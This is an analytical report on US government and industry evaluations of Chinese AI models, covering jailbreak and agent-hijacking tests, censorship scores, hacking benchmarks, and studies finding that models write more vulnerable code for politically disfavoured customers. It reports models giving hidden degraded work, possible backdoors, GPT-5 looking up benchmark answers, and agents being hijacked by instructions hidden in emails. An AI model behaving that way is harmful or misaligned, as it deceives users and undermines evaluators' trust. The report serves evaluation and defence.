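Hartford asked why CAISI had left out the open-weight models Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and predicted that testing them would show the problem was common among open models. He did not mention that CAISI had included gpt-oss, though in the same essay he called the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving figures. Cisco's jailbreak success rate for the smaller version was well below DeepSeek's but still almost 40% in conversations, and that figure may not apply to the larger one. In separate tests of the gpt-oss family, Cisco found that a model's size affected its resistance more than whether it was built for safety work.

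One comparison model was too few, and Cisco's November results confirm part of Hartford's prediction. Conversational attacks worked more often on the Mistral and Llama models than on DeepSeek V3.1, so DeepSeek might have looked ordinary if CAISI had tested those two models. But Microsoft's Phi-4, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-20b all did much better than V3.1, so a developer can release a model's weights and still train it to resist more attacks than V3.1 does.

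Hartford attributed DeepSeek's weakness to a smaller budget for safety training. He may be right, though he offered no evidence, and a company choosing a model would face the same risk whatever the cause. He also wanted a comparison with old American models such as GPT-3. This would help show whether Chinese developers were simply at an earlier stage, but few companies were choosing between DeepSeek and a model from 2020. His complaint that CAISI had not tested American models for pro-American bias is stronger, because CAISI measured only pro-Chinese bias.

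**Private benchmarks.** Hartford objected that outsiders can't reproduce results from tests that CAISI keeps secret. This is a fair criticism of any headline figure based on secret tests, particularly when the government publishing it also wants to promote its own industry. But CAISI has good reason to keep tests secret. Developers can train on public questions, which is the reason Clark gave for keeping Anthropic's tests secret, and agents can look up the answers, as GPT-5 did on Cybench. CAISI could meet much of the objection by publishing sample questions with the models' answers, or by letting an independent group run the private tests.

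Much of the capability comparison used public benchmarks, which anyone with enough computing power can rerun. Outsiders can also run similar hijacking tests with AgentDojo. Cisco's results already provide independent evidence that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than gpt-oss, but they don't confirm that the gap is as large as CAISI found.

Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that NIST had provided no methodology. This misstates the cost claim, which was about the cost of completing tasks. The statement about methodology conflicts with Daily Security Review's account, in which CAISI explained how it had matched the models.

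Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than the American ones. He advised anyone building a product to add a guard model, a separate model that checks both prompts and answers, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. This is sensible advice for jailbreaks, and it would give a self-hosted DeepSeek model some of the protection that customers of closed models may already have. But a guard model that checks for harmful content could still miss a hijacking, so a company using DeepSeek as an agent would also need to limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve every outgoing email.

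## Tests for censorship and politically triggered changes in code

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation also measured how closely DeepSeek's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP) positions on political questions. Journalists and academics have run many similar tests on Chinese models. Since late 2025, security firms have also looked for political influence in the code these models write.

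### How CAISI scores an answer

CAISI asked each model 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. It checked the answers against CCP talking points that it considers inaccurate or misleading. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the resulting CCP narrative score as the average percentage of talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question:

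score = average over all questions of (talking points the answer agrees with ÷ talking points for that question)

For example, if a question has four talking points and the answer repeats one of them, the model scores 25% on that question.

NIST presents the results as a measure of censorship, but the score mainly captures slanted answers. A refusal repeats no talking points, so a model that refused every question would score zero, the same as a model that answered them all frankly.

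A score of 100% is also unrealistic, because a model would have to repeat every talking point on every subject, which even a Chinese government spokesperson probably wouldn't do. CAISI could make the scale easier to interpret by scoring some official Chinese statements as if they were a model's answers.

NIST doesn't state in its summaries whether people or software graded the answers, or how often two graders would agree. A balanced answer may describe Beijing's position without endorsing it, and a careless grader could count that as agreement.

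### The scores for DeepSeek and Kimi

V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, Ticong reports, while the American models agreed with 2–3%.

NIST's headline ratio, "four times as many" misleading narratives, is easy to misread and not very stable because it compares small percentages. V3.1's score of 12% in Chinese is four times the American score if the latter is 3%, and six times if it is 2%. In English, the ratio is only about two. V3.1 avoided 88% of the talking points in Chinese and 95% in English, but a reader who sees only "four times" might think most of DeepSeek's answers are propaganda.

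In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released that month. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

These scores are not comparable with the September ones, because CAISI had since added questions and talking points. V3.1 might also have scored far above 12% on the new questions if they were more sensitive, so the results don't show that Kimi is more slanted than V3.1. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as R1-0528, which CAISI tested on the same expanded set and called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

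The rest of the Kimi evaluation mostly measured capability. NIST called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models solved 40% of the Cybench hacking exercises. Kimi fixed 56% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and V3.1 fixed 55%. Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. NIST reported no hijacking or jailbreaking results for Kimi.

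### Refusals and slanted answers

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to engage, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades the question.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times per model. Some of the questions were based on events censored on social media and on Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, a Chinese model from 2023, about 60%. The Western models refused at most 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4o never refused.

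About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the Western models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but someone who had never heard of Liu might believe this answer.

The nonprofit SpeechMap asked successive DeepSeek models 50 China-related questions in English, Chinese and Finnish, and used another AI model to classify the responses as complete, evasive or refusals. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, the original V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in Chinese. The figure fell to 30% for R1 and 2%, or one question, for R1-0528. Most of R1-0528's other answers were evasive, often official slogans, so a test that counted only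 refusals would have missed most of the change. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the original R1.

SpeechMap's results support CAISI's finding that R1-0528 was especially slanted in Chinese. The China Media Project suspects that DeepSeek tightened control because its success attracted official attention. Liang Wenfeng met China's premier on the day of R1's release and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping the next month. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the data don't show why the company changed its models.

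Some people outside China have tried to uncensor DeepSeek by removing its refusals. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues argue that this doesn't remove the slant, because a model trained to select favourable facts will still do so when it answers. They tested models from ten companies, including some that others had built on Chinese models, and found that none was completely free of official guidance. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't show how common slanted answers are.

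Most of these tests ask about China, but *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi K2.5 soon moved on to praising the Communist Party's leadership. The table shows how often Chinese positions displaced much or all of the answer on the ten worst-affected topics, excluding Taiwan's results.

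| Model | English (%) | Mandarin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| Z.ai GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 | about 14 | about 14 |

Biased answers were much rarer across all 40 topics, at 551 of 5,760 in the main English test. Questions about food and geography drew none unless they concerned Taiwan. Qwen did well on most other subjects, but its answer to a question about Taiwan's cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan belongs to China.

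CEIAS asked each question only once per model and language and used Claude to score the answers. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, which can send requests to hosts with different settings. Despite these limitations, the gap between languages is too large to dismiss for three of the four models.

### What comes from the weights and what from a filter

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the slant it measured can't have come from the app's filter. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a study of models' internal workings, also found a pattern associated with alignment to the Chinese government in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3.

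The company Interpretic AI reported in October 2026 that it had largely removed censorship from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B by editing the model's weights. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Interpretic asked the model Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and grading software judged 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions censored before the edit and 4 afterwards. Interpretic published the edited model itself and did not say whether people had checked the grading. Its test also doesn't address Colville and colleagues' objection, because a model can give a substantial answer that is still slanted.

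Some censorship seems to happen outside the model's weights. SpeechMap reported many errors when it sent sensitive questions to Qwen-Max, a closed model, and a suspected extra filter in Alibaba's service. Pan and Xu saw whole conversations disappear during manual tests.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to each model and measured how far its answers differed from those of a mostly Western group of models. The results are harder to fit with the other evidence. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. If the weights alone determined the slant, the two should have behaved alike, so Amazon's copy may have run with different instructions or settings.

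Filters might also explain why testers disagree about whether language affects the results. CAISI, SpeechMap and CEIAS all found more slant in Chinese. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, found almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Its testers used finished chatbots, which may apply the same filter in every language.

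In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked five Chinese chatbots about false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. The failures included statements that Taiwan is part of China, which is a position in a political dispute and harder to grade than a false claim about an event.

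### China's rules on AI content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they open to the public.

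Technical standards turn these broad terms into a test. According to CEIAS, a developer must submit a set of 2,000 questions covering political and other risks, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords to block. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

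CEIAS suggests that these rules explain why models repeat Chinese positions on other countries. Companies probably write the harmless test questions themselves, so a model could pass while overreacting to any mention of protest or human rights.

The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and applications that are not offered to that public. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically on publishing weights. A developer might therefore be able to publish an uncensored model for foreigners and add the censorship only to its Chinese service. Developers don't do this, probably in part because maintaining two versions costs more and an uncensored release would be politically risky for a company that depends on the regulator's approval.

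Pan and Xu tested explanations other than regulation. Decades of censorship have removed information from the Chinese-language internet, so a model trained on it may have less to draw on. That should mainly affect answers in Chinese, but the Chinese models also refused more often than Western ones in English, and the gap between the two groups was larger than the gap between languages. The gap between the groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes a general difference in training or ability a less likely explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that was released before the Measures took effect, refused just 10% of questions in Chinese. But it came out of academic research, which might also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

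### Tests of Western models' political slant

Researchers have tested Western models for political slant, though rarely in the way they test Chinese ones. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, and most scored left of centre. He also showed that modest fine-tuning could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested Western and Chinese models on the same foreign-policy scenarios. DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation, especially in scenarios involving the US, Britain and France. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, noted that xAI's Grok had described Elon Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

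CAISI put its questions about China to American models too, but checked the answers only for Chinese talking points. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an academic comparison of R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored both models for Chinese propaganda and anti-American sentiment. Neither CAISI's check nor these scores would detect an answer slanted in America's favour.

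*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* included 100 questions about sensitive American politics, and none of the models, including R1, stood out. But the comparison models were mostly Western, so the test would not have revealed a slant they all shared. To test for one, CAISI could write a matching list of misleading American government talking points and score every model on both lists.

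None of this invalidates the results for Chinese models. Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content, and the gap in refusals between DeepSeek and GPT-4o is large. An equivalent test of American models would show whether they have a comparable problem on other subjects.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1's code

Political training could also affect tasks that have nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote more vulnerable code for customers the Chinese government dislikes. (The finding had first appeared in September, according to OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025).)

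CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the design:

1. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography.
2. They told the model who the code was for, using 121 versions of the instructions. Some named a kind of organisation, some a place or group such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs, and some both.
3. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model.
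4. Another AI model rated each answer's security from 1 to 5.

The evaluators ran the full R1 weights directly, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the results. The customer's identity was irrelevant to the task and should not have changed the code.

When the prompt didn't say who the code was for, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, close to the 16% that Uren reports for a Western open-weight model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra vulnerable program in every 12.

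The Tibet result is weaker evidence than it looks because CrowdStrike compared 120 versions of the instructions with the baseline. Each version produced 250 answers, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 when no customer was named. In a single comparison, a rise that large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, but across 120 comparisons, about two should show one by chance. Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking result, since it didn't publish rates for most of the others.

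CrowdStrike's better evidence is that the significant increases included several politically sensitive subjects, among them Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), the Uyghurs and Tibet. Increases due to chance would be no more likely for those subjects than for others. If CrowdStrike published all 121 rates, others could check the pattern and see whether code for an industrial control system in the US was better than code for one in Tibet.

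The grading is another uncertainty. A person who scored 85 of the answers agreed with the AI grader 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. Occasional grading errors could create a gap only if they affected some customers more than others. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the customer's name from the grader, which might have its own associations with the word "Uyghur".

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 wrote a working site but left the panel for managing users' accounts open to anyone. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. The flaws were milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website.

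R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the work in detail in its reasoning and then declined in one sentence. A test based on questions about history would not detect these political refusals, because they occur in response to coding requests.

### Qwen3-Coder and the American defence contractor

Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models for customers, published a stricter test in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Hirundo repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the named customer. The service let users register, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as hackable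 if at least one attack worked, so the result didn't depend on an AI grader's opinion.

The model built 190 apps for each of three customers: an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It also built 190 with no customer named and 190 for a football fan club as neutral controls. The table compares Hirundo's main results with CrowdStrike's, using absolute rates for Qwen from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*.

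| Test | Flawed code for the sensitive customer | Flawed code for the comparison | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, CrowdStrike | 27.2% (Tibet) | 19% (no customer) | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Hirundo | 70% (US contractor) | 59% (Chinese contractor) | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder, told to write secure code | 74% (US contractor) | 59% (neutral) | 15 |

Hirundo's headline claims that apps for the American contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable, which is the relative difference between 70% and 59%. With 190 apps in each group, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Apps for the Hong Kong group were also 28% more likely than the neutral ones to let any user read everyone else's secrets.

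The Chinese contractor is a good control because it rules out that the model writes worse code for any defence company. The Hong Kong result has no such control. Hirundo could have added a democracy group from elsewhere, such as one in Poland, to test whether the model reacts to Hong Kong or to activism.

Hirundo tested one small model on one task, which it chose because a small trial of 11 tasks had shown the clearest gap there. The three headline gaps also use different comparisons: with a Chinese contractor, with neutral customers, and with neutral customers after the model was told to write secure code. Choosing among several comparisons makes it easier to find a significant gap. No outside group had replicated the study by the start of November. Hirundo also sells the remedy, though it has published its modified Qwen3-Coder for anyone to download.

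Uren (2026) pointed out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed 59% of the time. This model's code needs a separate security check before it goes online, whoever the customer is.

Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, had reported a much bigger effect earlier in the year. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) says that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the user appeared to work for the US government. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's code became more secure. Because the models often refused, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. That averages fewer than eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 versions of the instructions, so the 130% figure may be far from the true value.

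Its strongest evidence concerns refusals. The researchers wrote matching requests about China and Russia, such as asking for a tool to detect Chinese government hackers or Russian hackers. They write that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russian one in every case, but their chart shows average refusal rates no higher than 80%.

### Sabotage or a side effect of training

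Some people have treated these results as evidence of sabotage. LaHood, the congressman behind the bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said that CrowdStrike's research showed the CCP would "use any tool at its disposal" against US security. Luria describes the earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors". But CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code, and Booz Allen said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix to its study that it can't tell whether anyone planted the gap.

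The main reason to suspect sabotage is which users get the worse code. Chinese intelligence would want to break into an American defence contractor, and Booz Allen found that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws.

Other details don't fit sabotage well. A saboteur would want the Falun Gong to use the code, but R1 refused to write it almost half the time. In CrowdStrike's Tibet example, some of the code wasn't valid, so the customer would have noticed. Any hacker, not just Chinese intelligence, could exploit the flaws CrowdStrike describes, such as missing logins and insecurely stored passwords. R1 also wrote worse code for the Islamic State, which suggests it reacts to groups it has learned to associate with something bad.

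CrowdStrike's explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour has unintended effects elsewhere. Training R1 to give negative political answers about the Falun Gong might also have taught it to do worse work for them. This explanation is plausible for groups that Chinese censors target, but less so for an American defence contractor, which the content rules don't mention.

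General sensitivity to context seems a less likely cause. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning an industry, such as defence or nuclear power, changes the security of a model's code. It found no significant effect across six models, including R1 and a Qwen3 model. It didn't test political triggers, and its automated scanners missed many real flaws.

Hirundo's modified model offers some support for the view that the gaps are a side effect of political alignment. After the company trained Qwen3-Coder further to remove that alignment, the three headline gaps were no longer significant. A separate, deliberately planted trigger would probably have survived, unless the training happened to disrupt it too. But in another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly worse code for the American contractor than for a neutral customer, so political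 alignment may not be the whole cause.

A more direct test would start with a Western model that shows no such gaps. Researchers could fine-tune it on CCP-aligned political answers, with no code in the training data, then repeat Hirundo's experiment. If the new model wrote worse code for the same customers, political training alone would be enough to cause the effect. If it didn't, sabotage would remain possible, along with other accidental causes such as associations in the original training data.

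## The 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI last published a CCP narrative score in November 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 it released evaluations of four newer Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in September. The table shows which subjects CAISI published results on. It leaves out the GLM-5.3 assessment, which was about cyber capabilities.

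| Evaluation | Hacking ability | Agent hijacking | Refusal of harmful requests | CCP narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for cyber and biology | No |
| Kimi K3, with the UK, July 2026 | Yes | No | Only during hacking tasks | No |

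Censorship is still part of CAISI's job. NIST's page on the renamed centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "malign foreign influence" and possible backdoors in adversaries' systems among the things to evaluate, and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus of the centre's national security tests. CAISI may have kept asking its 190 or more political questions without publishing the answers.

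CAISI's results don't include slant scores for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they can't show whether these models are less slanted than earlier ones. In 2026, CEIAS found a strong slant in the earlier GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

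To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every task, choosing the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. On the scale CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task is:

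p = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) / 400))

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The eight-month figure is an average across fields in which V4 Pro's results varied widely. It scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than Opus 4.6. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking exercises, it solved about 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's figure from a subset of the exercises.) The hacking score is a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than the average, which also includes mathematics.

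DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including the hacking exercises and PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, though it could still have chosen a list that happened to suit American models.

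In 2025, CAISI found an American model cheaper to use than DeepSeek's V3.1. In 2026, it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This more favourable result is some evidence against Hartford's accusation that CAISI's work on DeepSeek was a political exercise.

The evaluation covers only V4 Pro's capabilities, not whether it refuses harmful requests or how easily an attacker can hijack it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* covered refusals. V4 Pro blocked every harmful request that FAR.AI made directly, but jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time.

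CAISI had tested DeepSeek V4's safeguards by July, when it used the model for comparison in its GLM-5.2 assessment. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models CAISI had tested, including DeepSeek V4, and that it answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, again including DeepSeek V4.

### GLM-5.2's hacking ability

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the broadest of CAISI's 2026 evaluations. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

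One of the two main hacking tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The benchmark has 41 tasks, each on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software checks which of 16 milestones the exploit reaches, from triggering the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, where the program runs whatever code the attacker wants. CAISI reports the share of all milestones reached, so a model can get a respectable score without completing any attack.

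| Model | ExploitBench: milestones reached (%) | CTF-Archive-Diamond: exercises solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | 57 | 66 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 41 | 71 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 21 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not published | 32 |

For these capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the developers' external filters switched off, but it left every model's trained refusals in place. Those refusals could have lowered the score of any model that declined to write exploits. GLM-5.2 never refused to write them in CAISI's separate refusal test, so its score is probably a fair measure of its ability under these conditions.

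The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, reached a similar result with its own tests. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at the time of testing. It matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, which puts it four months behind. On cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to connect single steps into a whole attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

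AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

### HijackEval

HijackEval is CAISI's private test of agent hijacking. Like the 2025 test, it is set in a simulated office. It covers four attacker tasks, with the attacker's instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents.

CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on a separate set of scenarios first, as an attacker might practise beforehand. For the real test, it used the attack that had worked best against each model for each combination of task and hiding place. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a much better result than that of the DeepSeek models of 2025, though those faced a different test.

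However, Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 to resist these public attacks. CAISI also used an automated system that invents attacks and refines them for each model. The system needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American ones.

The second result is a better guide to how GLM-5.2 would fare against a skilled attacker, but it covers only one attacker task and one hiding place, with five runs per model. GLM-5.2 might do better or worse in a different scenario.

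### Requests that GLM-5.2 refused and accepted

CAISI's test of cyber safeguards has 30 requests for help with tasks such as sabotage and evading security software, each with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of its 30 public jailbreaks.

CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each and counted how many messages it completed before refusing to continue. GLM-5.2 never refused, so although it would not help someone who announced a criminal plan, it would spend hundreds of steps building a working attack for someone who gave no reason.

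This policy is partly sensible, because security researchers also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious. But a criminal can leave out their purpose. A developer running a closed model can check the customer's identity or past activity before allowing such work. Z.ai can't do this for people who run the weights themselves.

GLM-5.2 would therefore appear safe on one of the two tests and unsafe on the other. Cisco's 2025 test of R1, which used blunt HarmBench requests, resembled the one GLM-5.2 did well on.

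CAISI (2026) treats even the poor results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The tests covered only jailbreaks by prompt and did not include a version of the model with its refusals removed.

### What the biology test measures

CAISI also asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions. This was its first evaluation of Chinese models to include biology results. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, both with and without a jailbreak. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models did. Jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, as they did with the cyber requests.

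The test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. An AI grader decided whether each answer fully complied with the request. CAISI also checked what share of a list of relevant keywords appeared in the answer, using a different list for each question. An answer that included the right keywords could therefore score well even if details such as quantities were wrong.

A high score therefore shows that GLM-5.2 will discuss the subject at length, but not that its answers would be useful to an attacker. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the same as Opus 4.8. This gives some reason to expect that its biology answers are about as accurate as an American model's, but exam questions are a poor substitute for having virologists check them.

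As in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, filters may explain part of the gap. The American models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5.5) had their developers' filters on, including any for biology, while GLM-5.2 had none.

CAISI may eventually publish evaluations that come closer to measuring danger. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, the extra help people get from a model.

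### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

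| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: milestones reached | 24% | 32% | Not given as a number |
| ExploitBench: tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not given as a number | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 reached almost a third of ExploitBench's milestones but did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it in about half. Kimi K3's true success rate on tasks like these is probably below about 7%.

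The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four connected sections. AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Each model made its attempts within a limit of 100 million tokens.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average, so the overall average of step 17 represents neither the successful attempt nor a typical failed one. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

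With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who loses little by failing doesn't need a reliable model. At a 10% success rate, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody is defending it, the model is not penalized for setting off security alerts, and the designers built in a route that works. A real company's network might have no such route, or the company might notice the intruder early in the attack.

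The testers did not measure Kimi K3's refusals separately, but its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the exploits or the network attack. The report doesn't cover biology, hijacking or censorship, because the testers limited its scope to publish results before the weights were released. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for the other models.

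### GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, and wanted time to test and strengthen its controls.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The assessment is the latest evaluation of a Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI news. The list does not mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's larger model from November.

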